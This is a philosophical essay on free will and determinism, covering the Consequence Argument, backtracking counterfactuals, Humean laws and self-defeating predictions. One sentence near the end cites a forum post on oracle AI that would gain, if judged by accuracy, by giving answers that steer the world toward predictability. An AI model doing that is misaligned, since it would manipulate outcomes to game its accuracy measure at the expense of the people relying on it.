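Screening off is too common to be what gives decisions their special place. Once we know whether the fiftieth domino in a row has fallen, knowing what knocked over the first doesn't help us predict whether the fifty-first will fall. Each domino is also a bottleneck. If determinism is true, the complete state of the universe at noon yesterday screens off everything that happened before then. Smoking screens off bad breath from cancer because it is a common cause of both, not a middle link between them. So a decision can screen off a person's history without giving the person any more control than a domino has.

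Decisions must differ from dominoes in some other way, and an obvious candidate is how they come about. A decision draws on what a person remembers, knows and wants, while a domino passes on a push. Ismael told Carroll that people distil beliefs and values from their experiences and store them in the brain, and that these play a "pivotal role" between stimulus and response when people decide.

Intervening only on the result a person expects can change her decision. If we tell the person who plans to get up at six that the early train isn't running, she may well decide to stay in bed. In a row of dominoes, by contrast, whether the last one will ring a bell or fall off the table has no effect on whether the fiftieth goes over. Ismael describes the way a decision depends on its expected outcome as "the signature of teleology", or action for the sake of an end. A person can also treat a prediction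 of her own decision as a reason to decide differently, which no domino can do.

This test groups a chess program with people, since its moves depend on the results it calculates. Ismael can accept this because she thinks agency comes in degrees. But her case then depends mainly on how the decision-making subsystem works, which the causal graph leaves out. The graph shows *B* only as a point with arrows going in and out, and it would show a domino the same way.

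### From causal graphs to physics

Deng and Landsman have a different complaint. They note that people have mostly used Bayesian networks, the mathematical theory behind causal graphs, in machine learning, forensic statistics and the social sciences. They call the theory's relationship to physics and free will "obscure", even if causes have a place in physics at some higher level. The graph of the early riser, for example, contains variables for a decision and a mood, and nobody knows how to define either in terms of particles.

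The definition of an intervention already uses the idea of a cause, as Ismael herself says, so the interventionist account doesn't derive causes from a physics that has none. It does explain how causal claims are related to one another and to experiments.

Physicists usually study part of the universe and treat the rest as background. If a player reaches over a billiard table and stops the ball, this is an intervention in a model of the table. In a larger model that includes the player, the hand's movement is one more motion that obeys the laws. Both descriptions are correct and use the same physics, but the boundary of the system lies in a different place in each.

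Pernu's discussion suggests an answer to the worry about particles. A person can greet someone with many different words and gestures, and each can involve countless arrangements of particles. The exact arrangement usually doesn't matter to whether a greeting takes place, so we should expect the greeting's cause to be equally coarse, such as a belief or a wish, which can also take many physical forms. A decision to get up at six would then correspond to a very large set of possible brain states, and we wouldn't need to know which one was actual.

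In her 2025 reply to commentators, Ismael explains how she thinks causal structure arises from physics. The fundamental laws are general constraints on what can happen. A world like ours also requires a low-entropy past and, for events near the surface of the earth, a gravitational field. It requires many local conditions too, which she calls scaffolding. For instance, mercury rises in a thermometer when the room gets warmer, but only while the glass is intact. She cites a 2023 work by Weinberger, Williams and Woodward as an attempt to describe some of this scaffolding.

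This fits awkwardly with her 2013 paper, in which she agreed with Pearl that causal relations are the basic building blocks and argued that the rules for a whole system derive from the rules for its parts. In 2025 she starts with the laws and builds up to causes. The later view answers Deng and Landsman better because it identifies what physics has to contribute, though the details are still missing.

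"The Open Universe" sketches how the calculation might go. An agent starts with what she can observe about the present, spreads probability over all the microscopic states that fit it, and uses the laws to work out what to expect if she performs a certain act. If she walks across a beach, for example, she should expect footprints. The calculation connects physics to the numbers in a causal graph, but it yields P(*E* | *B*), the probability of an outcome given that the act occurs. That equals P(*E* | do(*B*)) only if nothing in the past affects both the act and the outcome by separate routes. The laws of physics don't guarantee this, so researchers have to check it case by case, as they did with smoking.

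## Whether the past and the laws take control away from the agent

Even if decisions cause actions, determinism implies that the distant past and the laws together entail every decision. In the 1970s and 1980s, the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen turned this into the best-known argument that determinism rules out free will. Philosophers call people who accept that conclusion incompatibilists and people who reject it compatibilists. Ismael is an unusual compatibilist because she questions whether the past and the laws are as far beyond our control as van Inwagen assumes.

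### The Consequence Argument

Van Inwagen's informal version, which Evans quotes, is short. If determinism is true, what we do follows from the laws and from things that happened before we were born. Neither of these is up to us, so what we do isn't up to us either. Ismael's 2016 book sets the argument out in steps:

1. If determinism is true, every truth about the future follows from the facts of the past and the laws of nature.
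2. We have no control over the past.
3. We have no control over the laws of nature.
4. What we do follows from the past and the laws.
5. So we have no control over what we do.

The first step states determinism, and the fourth applies it to human actions. Anyone who accepts determinism therefore has to challenge the argument's assumptions about the past or the laws, or the inference to its conclusion.

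Take someone who got up at six this morning. Let *S* be the complete state of the universe long before she was born, *L* the laws, and *A* the fact that she got up. In *Can Physics Make Us Free?*, Pernu's more formal version turns on two lines:

If *S* and *L*, then *A*.

So if not *A*, then not both *S* and *L*.

In a deterministic world, an agent who got out of bed could have stayed there only if she could have done something that requires a different distant past or different laws. Van Inwagen thinks nobody can do such a thing, and concludes that she couldn't have stayed in bed.

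Some critics have attacked the logic of van Inwagen's argument, which relies on a rule he called beta. The rule seems safe in ordinary cases. If nobody can do anything about the river being in flood, or about the fact that a flood makes the ford impassable, then nobody can do anything about the ford being impassable. In 1996 the philosophers Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. Suppose a coin stays in a drawer all day. It doesn't land heads, and nobody could have made sure that it did. The same is true of tails. But anyone could have tossed the coin and so made sure that it landed one way or the other. So people can lack control over each of two facts and still have control over the two taken together. This creates a difficulty for van Inwagen's argument, because it combines the past with the laws.

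Van Inwagen later revised what he meant by having no control, and Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, argues that the newer version is valid. Roughly, we have no control over a fact if it would still have been a fact had we done anything else we were able to do. The coin is no longer a problem, because it might have landed heads if someone had tossed it. But the assumption about the past becomes harder to defend, because it now means that nothing anyone was able to do would have required the past to differ at all, even in the position of a single particle.

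### The same entailment from the future

The complete state of the universe a hundred years from now, together with Newton's laws, also entails that the woman got up at six this morning. Hoefer (2016) explains in *Review of J.T. Ismael, How Physics Makes Us Free* that Ismael wants readers to keep this symmetry in mind. Our actions follow from the future and the laws just as they follow from the past and the laws, yet hardly anyone feels that the future forces them to act. Hoefer thinks that noticing this can weaken the feeling that the past forces us to act.

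Entailment alone therefore doesn't take control away, since otherwise the future would take it away too. Van Inwagen can accept this, because his argument also assumes that the past is beyond our control. A parallel argument from the future would have to assume that the future is beyond our control, which few people believe before hearing an argument for it. The comparison doesn't refute his argument, but it shows that the argument depends almost entirely on a belief about the past that people seldom examine.

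### A different choice and a different past

Ismael does examine it. "Why should we hold fixed the past and the laws of nature?" she asks, in a line that Pernu quotes.

The billiard table shows how an earlier state can depend on a later one. After 3 seconds the ball is back where it started, now moving left. If it had been one centimetre further to the right at that moment, with the same velocity, it would have had to start one centimetre further to the left. As long as the laws stay the same, a different later state requires a different earlier one, but no influence travels back in time to move the ball.

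A big difference later may need only a tiny one earlier. Suppose the round obstacle is back on the table, and each collision with it multiplies small differences in the ball's path by ten. After eight collisions, a difference of one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) has become ten centimetres. So if the ball had ended up ten centimetres from where it actually did, it could have started only a nanometre from where it actually did, a difference no spectator would have noticed.

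Hoefer applies this idea to choices. He suggests that if Mary had chosen differently, certain microscopic features of the past would have been different. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because it reasons from a change at one time to a change at an earlier time. In Hoefer's account, our choices constrain both the past and the future, but very unevenly. They normally have large, visible consequences for the future, while requiring only that countless particles in the past were arranged in a way that fits the choice, given the laws. He puts "affect" in quotation marks when he applies it to the past, since he doesn't think our actions cause earlier events.

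This sounds like magic only if it means that people can change the past. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis drew a relevant distinction about laws. Lewis had just put his hand down on his desk. He argued that he could have raised it instead, even if determinism was true, and that some actual law would then not have held. He didn't think this meant he had the power to break a law of nature. Similarly, the early riser could have done something that would have required a slightly different past, without having the power to change the past. Loewer (2020), in *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, considers Lewis's diagnosis broadly right but his theory of counterfactuals defective. Loewer replaces that theory with one based on statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many particles, which he also uses to explain why people can influence the future.

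Everyone knows that nothing we do today makes any difference to the dinosaurs or to last night's dinner, so an incompatibilist may protest that everyone knows the past is fixed. But nobody knows from everyday experience whether a molecule in last night's soup would have been a nanometre to the left if they had got up later this morning. Hoefer's claim doesn't require the familiar past to depend on what we do now, and I think this makes it much more believable than it first sounds.

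Hoefer first defended the position in 2002, in "Freedom from the Inside Out", which Ismael came across only after she had done the work for her book. *Freedom vs. Eternalism* (Dumitrescu 2023), which raises objections to the position, reports that Hoefer traced the whole problem of free will to an assumption people make without noticing, the A-theory of time, on which time really passes. Hoefer recommended the B-theory instead, on which events stand in relations of earlier and later and none of them is objectively "now". If we think of the universe as a four-dimensional block, the slice that contains the early universe is no better a starting point for explaining the rest than the slice that contains a person's choice, so we can begin with the choice and work outward.

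Hoefer (2025), in *“Freedom from the Inside Out”: Revisited*, admits that most of the time he no longer believes in the block universe and does believe that time passes. He still thinks that people often act freely and that physics is no real threat to this, and he tries to adapt his central idea to a world where explanation is not fully symmetric in time. The backtracking counterfactual needs only deterministic laws that work in both directions. But the claim that a choice is as good a starting point as the early universe needs more, because if earlier states explain later ones in a way that later states don't explain earlier ones, an incompatibilist has a reason to begin with the past.

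### Laws as summaries of what happens

Ismael also denies that the laws are wholly independent of what we do. She relies on a view of laws called Humean, after David Hume, which Lewis put in its modern form. Lewis describes the world as an enormous mosaic of particular events, "just one little thing and then another". The laws belong to the best summary of the whole mosaic, the one that best combines simplicity with information about what happens.

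A universe might consist of twelve flashes of light, alternately red and green, beginning with red. "The colours alternate" is a very good summary, since from it and the colour of any one flash we can work out all the others. On the Humean view, this makes it a deterministic law. The law is true partly because the seventh flash is red, so the law didn't make that flash red.

The rival view is that laws govern, meaning that they exist over and above the events and produce later states from earlier ones. Loewer's *Two Accounts of Laws and Time* connects this disagreement to one about what gives time its direction. On either view, deterministic laws and a complete state entail every later state, so a Humean can't escape the Consequence Argument by denying the entailment. A Humean can instead deny that the laws are settled independently of human actions.

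Ismael compares the laws to the property of being a tragedy. As Deng and Landsman explain the comparison, Hamlet doesn't have to do what he does because he is in a tragedy. The play is a tragedy because of what he does. In the same way, our actions are part of the pattern of events, the pattern determines the laws, and so "our activities partly determine the laws". Ismael thinks that people then turn this upside down. They start to imagine the laws as "iron rails" that were there first and keep everyone on course. (Chris Dorst, another philosopher, has used the puzzle of devices that defy predictions to support the Humean view.)

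Pernu suspects that this gives up determinism, since laws that our actions can influence would surely no longer be deterministic. But that doesn't follow. The law of alternation depends on all twelve flashes, and it is still deterministic because, given the law, any one flash fixes the rest. Whether a law is deterministic depends on what it entails, not on what makes it a law.

A more serious difficulty is that one person's action contributes very little to the pattern. If the seventh flash had been green and the first six had stayed the same, the colours would no longer have alternated, and the law would have been different. If the law had stayed the same, the first six flashes would all have had the opposite colour. Both changes are drastic in a universe of twelve flashes. Our universe is far larger, and one person staying in bed would have made almost no difference to which summary is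 best. If Newton's laws were true, they would very probably still have been part of the best summary, and the particles would have been arranged slightly differently in the past. So even a Humean has reason to expect a different choice to go with a different past and the same laws.

### Local laws and global laws

Ismael doesn't treat all laws as summaries of this kind. She distinguishes local laws, which concern how small systems behave on their own and how they interact, from global laws, which describe the universe as a whole. She takes the local laws to be more basic, as she did the rules for a system's parts in her 2013 paper. Many philosophers presume instead that all truths about what could happen derive from global laws, but Ismael found no good argument for this. In the book, she associates the threat of determinism with the global laws, and these are the laws she thinks our actions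 help make up.

Hoefer is rightly puzzled by this. He asks readers to imagine a simple universe of particles with mass and electric charge. The particles obey Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, and Coulomb's law gives the forces between the charges. These laws seem local, since they describe how any few particles affect one another and physicists can study them in a laboratory. Yet if the description of the universe is complete, determinism follows directly from these laws, so the threat to the agent's control arises even without a global law.

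Perhaps the proviso is itself the global law, since it could be stated as the claim that nothing ever enters the universe from outside and disturbs the course of events. In a sense, that claim isn't settled until the end of time. But Hoefer replies that our actions don't help to make it true, because people have no power to cause outside disturbances.

Determinism doesn't always need such a proviso, either. It does in Newton's physics, where nothing limits how fast things can move, so particles that Hoefer calls "space invaders" could arrive from infinitely far away and upset every calculation. In electromagnetism set in special relativity, the structure of spacetime rules out such invaders, and any other disturbance would violate Maxwell's equations. These are again local laws, the kind Ismael doesn't ask us to regard as mere summaries.

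Hoefer also considers the conservation of energy and a law that the total rotation of the universe is zero. Both describe the universe as a whole, but in Newton's physics they follow from the initial state and the local laws, and they don't seem like things human choices could help bring about.

One possible reply appeals to gravity. Ismael points out in *Rethinking Time and Determinism* that Newton's theory makes the force on each particle depend on every other particle in the universe, however distant, so in one sense the theory isn't local. But this doesn't help with Hoefer's example from electromagnetism, where influences travel from place to place at a finite speed.

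In that 2023 work Ismael moves closer to Hoefer. She argues that energy is conserved in the universe as a whole because it is conserved in every local exchange and none can come from outside. Similarly, when friends play poker with their own cash, the total on the table stays the same all evening without anyone enforcing it, because whatever one player pays, another receives. Ismael thinks that determinism arises in this way too, and writes that global determinism "adds nothing to local constraints". This clarifies what she means by a global law, but it gives up the idea that the threat comes from the global laws. She now relies more on two other arguments: that past events determine an action only if nothing else exists to interfere, and that, given relativity, no agent's own past is ever enough to determine what the agent does. Van Inwagen can answer the first by including in *S* the fact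 that nothing else exists.

Hoefer's last criticism is that Ismael doesn't need the claim about laws. Saying that a law would have failed if Mary had chosen differently requires a controversial theory of what laws are. Ismael already accepts that the microscopic past would have been different, and one false premise is enough to make an argument unsound. Someone who relies only on this claim about the past can still hold that the laws are necessary, in as strong a sense as they like. This strategy seems better to me, and it would avoid Ismael's trouble with global laws.

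### Laws that are not yet in place

Deng and Landsman find a different problem in the same part of the book. Ismael holds that the laws are not "in place" before we act. That would be easy to understand if the future came into existence bit by bit, because the laws summarise the pattern of events and would be unfinished as long as the pattern was. But elsewhere in the book she defends the block universe, in which past, present and future events exist together. Deng and Landsman allow that some philosophers think a universe can both unfold and exist as a block. They complain that Ismael leaves readers to work out how, and they see a threat of "metaphysical incoherence" if nobody can.

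Ismael's comparison with fiction makes this harder. The events of *Anna Karenina* have their own timeline, separate from the one in which Tolstoy wrote the book. Ismael warns against confusing the two by supposing that the book is already complete at some moment in Anna's life. But she also says that each of us is the only author of our own life, which leaves no outside time in which anything could be complete.

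Ismael's 2023 chapter contains material for a reply. Ismael argues there that a four-dimensional description doesn't imply that the future is "already there". "Already" means before now, and future events don't happen before now. People who say that the whole block is already there are imagining it as an object in some further time, and there is no further time. On this reading, saying that the laws aren't in place before we act means that nothing before the act is enough to make them laws. That is as true of a block universe as of a growing one. In the universe of twelve flashes, for example, the first six aren't enough to make it a law that all twelve alternate.

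This removes the contradiction, but it also makes the claim weaker than it sounds. The laws depend on our actions in the way a whole depends on its parts. They depend in the same way on every volcano and falling leaf, so this dependence can't be what gives people control over anything.

### What an incompatibilist can still say

An incompatibilist could concede that the microscopic past depends on our choices but argue that this doesn't matter, because our upbringing, which we don't influence, greatly influences our decisions. Sean Carroll has written that the Consequence Argument no more rules out free will than the reversible laws of particles rule out the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that entropy increases. According to Pernu, the incompatibilist can argue that compatibilists appeal to large-scale, one-way processes to explain how decisions affect the future, so they can't ignore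 those processes when they lead from the past to the decisions.

Pernu therefore lets *S* cover all the microscopic variation that fits the large-scale course of events from the distant past up to the action. All of these microscopic states lead to the same decision, so the variation makes no difference to it. But this definition selects the states partly by the decision they lead to. If we include every microscopic state that fits the large-scale conditions at the start, some may lead to another decision, just as two nearly identical billiard shots can send a ball to different parts of the table.

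The night worker in the earlier example decides to get up at six with probability 0.3. In a deterministic world, one natural way to read this number is that about 30 per cent of the microscopic states that fit the worker's history lead to that decision. On this reading, the large-scale past doesn't settle the decision. In other cases it nearly does, since almost none of the states that fit an ordinary person's history lead to a decision to jump off a roof. Determinism doesn't determine how often the large-scale past settles what people decide, which is a question for psychology and neuroscience.

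A better objection is that the night worker never chose the microscopic state either. If the decision depended on where some molecules were thirty years ago, the worker seems lucky rather than in control. Ismael can reply, as with the years of early shifts, that the molecules act through the worker's own judgement and don't override it. This reply comes from her theory of self-governing systems, not from the symmetry of the laws or the dependence of the past on our choices.

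Deng and Landsman predict that Ismael's book will convert hardly any incompatibilists. She argues that the Consequence Argument applies fundamental laws where it should use the large-scale physics of causes and decisions. Deng and Landsman expect her opponents to reply that she uses large-scale physics where fundamental laws belong. Their prediction is probably right, because the two sides can agree on every physical fact and still disagree about what control requires.

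Evans says that people ask a free agent to be the source of its actions and to have real alternatives. Ismael has a good deal to offer on the first. On the second, an incompatibilist will accept that the early riser could have stayed in bed only if this was possible with exactly the same past and laws. Determinism rules that out by definition, and no further discovery about the direction of time could change this. But it is not obvious why anyone should want this kind of alternative. If she could have stayed in bed with exactly the same past, her reasons, her character and every step of her deliberation would have been the same in both cases, and nothing about her would explain why she got up.

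## What happens when a system is told what it will do

Unlike a domino, a very simple machine can respond to a forecast of its own behaviour. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light the box will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Philosophers call this kind of machine a counterpredictive device.

The box is easy to build. It could have two buttons, labelled "green" and "red", each wired to the lamp of the other colour. Pressing a button closes a circuit and lights a lamp, all of which can happen under deterministic laws. Ismael points out that any system able to compute a function with two possible values could do the same job. So could a short computer program that prints 0 when it receives 1 and 1 when it receives 0.

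Now suppose that a Laplacean intelligence lives in the same universe as the box. Ismael calls such a predictor a natural oracle. We ask it which colour the box will flash at noon, and it has to enter its honest answer at 11.59. If determinism is true, what the oracle knows entails the colour of the flash, so it should get the answer right. But the box will flash red if the oracle enters "green" and green if it enters "red".

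In "The Open Universe", Ismael turns this into a bet. Anyone who pays a dollar can win $10,000 by predicting what a simple deterministic switch will do, but they have to tell the switch their prediction first. Nobody should take the bet, however much physics they know.

### Why the forecast fails

An observer outside the universe could predict the flash without difficulty. Rummens and Cuypers (2010), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, use three short equations to explain why. Let *U*₀ be the state of the universe at the start, *P* the forecast that the predictor enters, *A* the colour that the box flashes, and *P*\* the outside observer's forecast. For the outside observer, the equations are:

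*P* = *g*(*U*₀)

*A* = *h*(*U*₀)

*P*\* = *A*

The functions *g* and *h* come from the laws. Together with the initial state, they determine both the predictor's forecast and the flash. The outside observer's forecast isn't an event in the universe, so it can simply take whatever value *A* has. The predictor inside the universe needs its own forecast to match the flash, so for it the third equation becomes:

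*P* = *A*

There are now three equations but only two unknowns. The first two already settle both values, and determinism doesn't guarantee that they will be equal. With the light box they can't be equal, because the box makes *A* equal to not-*P*. The predictor would have to solve *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution.

Suppose the predictor enters "green" whenever its calculations fail to produce an answer. It will then enter "green", and the box will flash red. Rummens and Cuypers point out that everyone can know this in advance, including the predictor. But the predictor can't use this knowledge to enter a correct forecast, because if it entered "red" the box would flash green. No forecast entered into the box can be correct, but people can still know what the box will do if they keep their forecasts to themselves. A predictor that has to enter whatever it believes can't even have a correct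 belief about the flash.

More information about the past wouldn't help the predictor. As Ismael explains, the flash depends partly on the forecast, so the predictor has to work out what it will predict. Doing so gives it a reason to change the prediction, and then it has to start again.

Ismael argues that the puzzle remains even if we treat the pressed button as only a pressed button, not a prediction. The predictor is then a channel carrying information from the past, enough to fix the colour of the flash, to a machine that produces the other colour. Gathering so much information might take too much energy or give off too much heat, but she thinks obstacles of this kind are too superficial to resolve the conflict. In her view, no natural oracle can exist, because nothing inside the universe can have all the information that fixes the flash.

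### Popper, Scriven and the question of speed

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that prediction has limits even in classical physics. He wanted to show that the indeterminism of quantum mechanics was less new than people thought. One of his arguments was about a computer that has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about its own consistency. Kurt Gödel had shown that such questions can be undecidable. Rummens and Cuypers answer that we could build a computer that responds to every such question with an error message, which would be easy to predict. In 1960 Donald MacKay argued that a person's choice remains "logically indeterminate" until they make it, even if their brain is deterministic.

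Michael Scriven's 1965 paper "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior" introduced the contrary agent into the debate. In Scriven's version, the agent has the same information as the predictor and can do the same calculations, so the agent works out the forecast without being told and then does something else.

This makes speed important. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the time the predictor and the agent each need depends on how much the other calculates. Each might have enough time to finish if the other stopped at some point, but it doesn't follow that both can finish.

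If the predictor is faster, it can wait until the agent has no time left to react and then forecast correctly. If the agent is faster, it can work out the predictor's last forecast and still act against it. If both are infinitely fast, the calculation switches back and forth between the two answers and never settles. Rummens and Cuypers doubt that a forecast made too late for the agent to react counts as a prediction. They require the predictor to commit to a forecast at a definite time that leaves the agent long enough to respond. In Ismael's version, the rule that the forecast must go into the box has the same effect, because the box responds after the predictor, however fast the predictor is.

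Scriven concluded that the available information implies either a false prediction of the agent's choice or none. Rummens and Cuypers think this confuses what the information entails with what a physical system can work out from it. In a deterministic universe, complete information about the past and the laws entails the choice, and an outside observer could infer it. The agent couldn't defy the observer's forecast, *P*\*, because its action, *A*, would have to be not-*P*\*. Since *P*\* equals *A*, the agent would have to do the opposite of what it does.

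### Stable predictions

Most forecasts cause no trouble of this sort. When astronomers calculate where Jupiter will be next year, they can safely ignore the tiny gravitational pull their computers exert on the planet. Other forecasts help make themselves true, as when an influential analyst predicts that a share price will rise and people buy the shares. Ismael calls this positive interference. She calls it negative interference when a forecast makes itself false, as it does with the box.

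To see when a public forecast can be right, let *f*(*p*) be what happens after someone announces the forecast *p*. A stable prediction is one that stays true after it has been revealed, so it satisfies

*p* = *f*(*p*)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of *f*. If the forecast and the outcome can each only be yes or no, there are just four ways to respond:

| Response to the forecast | After "yes" | After "no" | Stable predictions |
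|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and act | yes | yes | "yes" |
| Ignore it and don't act | no | no | "no" |
| Do what it says | yes | no | both |
| Do the opposite | no | yes | none |

When a system is told a forecast of what it will do, every forecast turns out false only if the system always does the opposite, whereas any forecast is correct if the system always does what the forecast says.

Forecasts can also be probabilities. Suppose we change the box so that it accepts a probability *p* that it will flash green, and then flashes green with probability 1 − *p*, perhaps by spinning a wheel with a green sector of the right size. A forecast is now stable only if *p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 0.5. If someone enters 0.5 a thousand times, the box will flash green about 500 times, so the forecast is a good one. But it doesn't specify which light will come on next, which the Laplacean intelligence was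 supposed to know.

In an election, the outcome may be a share of the vote, which can take many values. Suppose that a candidate's supporters become complacent when the polls look good, so that her share is 0.9 − 0.5*p* after a published forecast of *p*. If the forecast is 0.8, she gets 0.5. If it is 0.5, she gets 0.65. The stable prediction is where the two numbers agree:

*p* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, so 1.5*p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.6

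Pollsters could find this value by trial and error if voters kept responding in the same way. If they began with 0.8 and used each result as their next forecast, they would publish 0.8, 0.5, 0.65, 0.575 and so on, halving their error each time. With the box that flashes green with probability 1 − *p*, the forecasts would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 and never reach 0.5. In that case the forecaster has to know the response function and solve the equation.

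Two papers published in 1954 made this point in general form. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about predicting social events such as price changes. Herbert Simon asked whether pollsters could publish accurate election forecasts when voters react to them. All three found that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

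A vote share lies between 0 and 1, so the result can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. As the forecast moves from 0 to 1, the result minus the forecast, *f*(*p*) − *p*, therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Since this difference never jumps, it must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast at that point is stable. To find it, forecasters need to know how people will vote if they hear no forecast and how the forecast will change their behaviour.

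The proof fails if the candidate's vote share jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose she gets 45 per cent whenever the published forecast puts her above half, and 55 per cent whenever it doesn't. Then every published forecast of her exact share is wrong, and so is every published forecast of whether she will win a majority. As a group, these voters behave like the light box.

There can also be more than one stable prediction. If a trusted analyst says a bank is about to fail, its customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the analyst says the bank is sound, it may survive. The analyst will be right either way, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one forecast to the other. The forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises this as a worry about AI systems built to answer questions. A system judged by the accuracy of its predictions has an incentive to give answers that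 make the world more predictable.

The effect of revealing a forecast depends on how people respond to it, so revealing one doesn't always make the future unstable. Many published forecasts of elections and prices can be right even though people react to them. A yes/no forecast given to one person is guaranteed to fail only if that person will do the opposite of what is forecast.

In her reply to the commentaries on "The Open Universe", Ismael accepts that people can often predict themselves correctly if they choose to do what they predicted. Her husband's prediction about her dinner can also come true after it is read aloud to her, if she still wants the dish. But she claims that she *can* act against any prediction she hears. She invites doubters to take as long as they like to make a prediction, tell her what it is, and see who wins. Other people may have to hide their predictions from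 her to keep them true, and she calls this "exactly the sense in which the say is ultimately mine".

A determinist can reply that the past already fixes whether a person will be contrary on a given evening. That is true, and a forecaster who knew she would cooperate could safely tell her the forecast. But whether it came true would still depend on what she decided to do about it. This claim is weaker than the claim that revealing forecasts destabilises the future, but the mathematics supports it.

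### Messages from the future

Ismael compares the oracle and the box to a loop in time. If determinism is true, complete information about the past is as good as information about the future, so giving the box that information is like sending a message from the flash back to the moment before it.

She borrows an example of a real loop from the philosopher of physics John Earman. A rocket can fire a probe into its own past, and does so unless a safety switch is on. The switch comes on only if a sensor has detected the probe arriving. If the rocket fires the probe, the sensor detects it, the switch comes on and the rocket doesn't fire. If the rocket doesn't fire, the sensor detects nothing, the switch stays off and the rocket fires. The best-known puzzle of this kind is the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather before his father's conception.

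Some loops have consistent solutions. Suppose the rocket could launch the probe at any strength from 0 to 1, and a returning probe of strength *x* reduced the launch strength to 1 − *x*. A launch at strength 0.5 would then be consistent, for the same reason that 0.5 was a stable prediction for the box with the wheel. Ismael mentions work by Frank Arntzenius and Tim Maudlin on fixed points of this kind, but adds that counterpredictive devices won't in general meet the conditions for them.

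For loops without such a solution, the usual answer is that something goes wrong. The time traveller slips on a banana peel, or his gun jams. This avoids a contradiction, but the universe must have started out in a way that always leads to some accident. Ismael doesn't find this surprising where time travel is possible. She would find it very surprising in an ordinary deterministic universe without time loops, because the laws there don't restrict how things start in this way. She takes this as a sign that the story of the oracle and the box contains a mistaken assumption, which she thinks is that the oracle exists.

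Adlam (2023), in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence is Not Statistical*, argues that the universe contains no processes that people could join into a contradictory loop. She proposes a rule called consistent chaining, under which the output of a process that runs forward in time can serve as an input only to other processes that run forward in time. A decision takes memories as input and produces an action as output, so under this rule the action can influence only what comes later. Adlam concludes that the barrier to influencing the past is absolute, not just a very reliable result of rising entropy.

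In her commentary on "The Open Universe", Adlam gives a simpler example. A process turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. If someone connects the output back to the input so that the two must be the same, a 0 has to be a 1 and a 1 has to be a 0. Adlam calls this a logical contradiction. Ismael answers that it would be one only if the process were completely isolated and deterministic. Real processes are open to outside influences, and a meteor could always strike the equipment before the loop is complete. If such loops were possible, Ismael would expect strange physical correlations but no contradictions.

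In her 2023 paper, Adlam accepts that it is logically possible for accidents to prevent every contradiction, but says that this would require "apparently inexplicable coincidences" which nobody observes. Her example is a loop containing two channels, each of which copies a bit correctly 99 per cent of the time, and a device that flips the bit once. The loop is consistent only if exactly one of the channels makes an error. In a thousand such loops, the two thousand channels would normally make about 20 errors, but consistency would require 1,000. Adlam thinks that channels with an error rate of 50 per cent are no longer the same processes as before.

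Ismael is right about the logic, as Adlam concedes. But the errors would occur in every loop, whatever the equipment and however carefully people had tested it, so anyone who saw them would look for a law behind them rather than treat them as unrelated accidents. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. Ismael says that it doesn't affect Adlam's main point, and both think the world we know contains no such loops.

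The grandfather paradox itself is still in dispute. Yael Loewenstein writes that it "continues to resist solution" in the title of an article for Organon F's 2026 special issue on Lewis's "The Paradoxes of Time Travel".

### Whether the impossibility needs an explanation

Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin, who wrote the introduction to that issue, have also written about the light box. In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* (2021), they argue that we can resolve the puzzle without denying that a natural oracle is possible. They also point out that the puzzle doesn't need determinism, because an all-knowing being could receive its information directly from the future, pass it on to the box and face the same difficulty.

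Suppose someone says that they correctly predict you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and that because you have heard this you will choose not to have them. They have contradicted themselves, so we can explain why what they said can't be true without a theory of spacetime or an all-knowing being. In the same way, a perfect predictor might exist alongside a box that reliably does the opposite of what it is told it will do, but the predictor can't give the box a correct forecast.

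Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the situation is logically impossible and that we don't strictly need an explanation, but he thinks we should prefer to have one if we can find it. Mathematicians who have proved a theorem often look for another proof that shows why it is true. Someone who asks what happens when an unstoppable force meets an immovable object could be told that the two can't both exist, but they learn more if told that there is no greatest possible force.

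Dorst uses a story about two colleagues to try to show that there is something to explain. Avi has made a guess about the laws and about the complete state of the universe at some past time. Trey plans to build a counterpredictive device, calculate from her guess what the device will do, and feed it the result. If he succeeds and makes no mistakes, her guess must be wrong, even if she changes it after hearing about his plan. Dorst finds it mysterious that Trey's plans could prevent her from guessing correctly about things that seem to be settled already.

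The story is also an objection to Ismael's 2019 solution. She argues that nothing inside the universe can know everything needed to predict the flash. Dorst replies that Avi doesn't need to know it, since a lucky guess would raise the same problem. He also imagines a small universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules determine which cells are occupied at the next step. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant might explore all of it and piece together its complete state at some earlier time. The inhabitant might not be able to prove that nothing lay beyond the edges, but could assume it and be right.

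Dorst's own explanation relies on the Humean view of laws, which Ismael had used to solve the puzzle in her 2016 book. On this view, the laws summarize everything that happens, so they depend partly on Avi's guess and on what Trey's device does. Dorst compares Avi to someone who has to guess which melody a pianist is playing by striking a note on the same piano. If someone has arranged the notes so that every guess changes the melody, even an expert will guess wrong. On the rival view that laws govern events, the laws are already there when Avi guesses, and Dorst finds no explanation of why Avi has to get them wrong.

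Dorst says that this explanation works only if there are no facts yet about what the device will do. That rules out the block universe and requires either presentism, on which only the present exists, or a growing block, on which the past and present exist but the future doesn't. He admits that presentism seems to conflict with some of our best physics, and that few people have explored how to combine it with Humean laws. Ismael accepts the block universe, so she couldn't adopt his solution as it stands.

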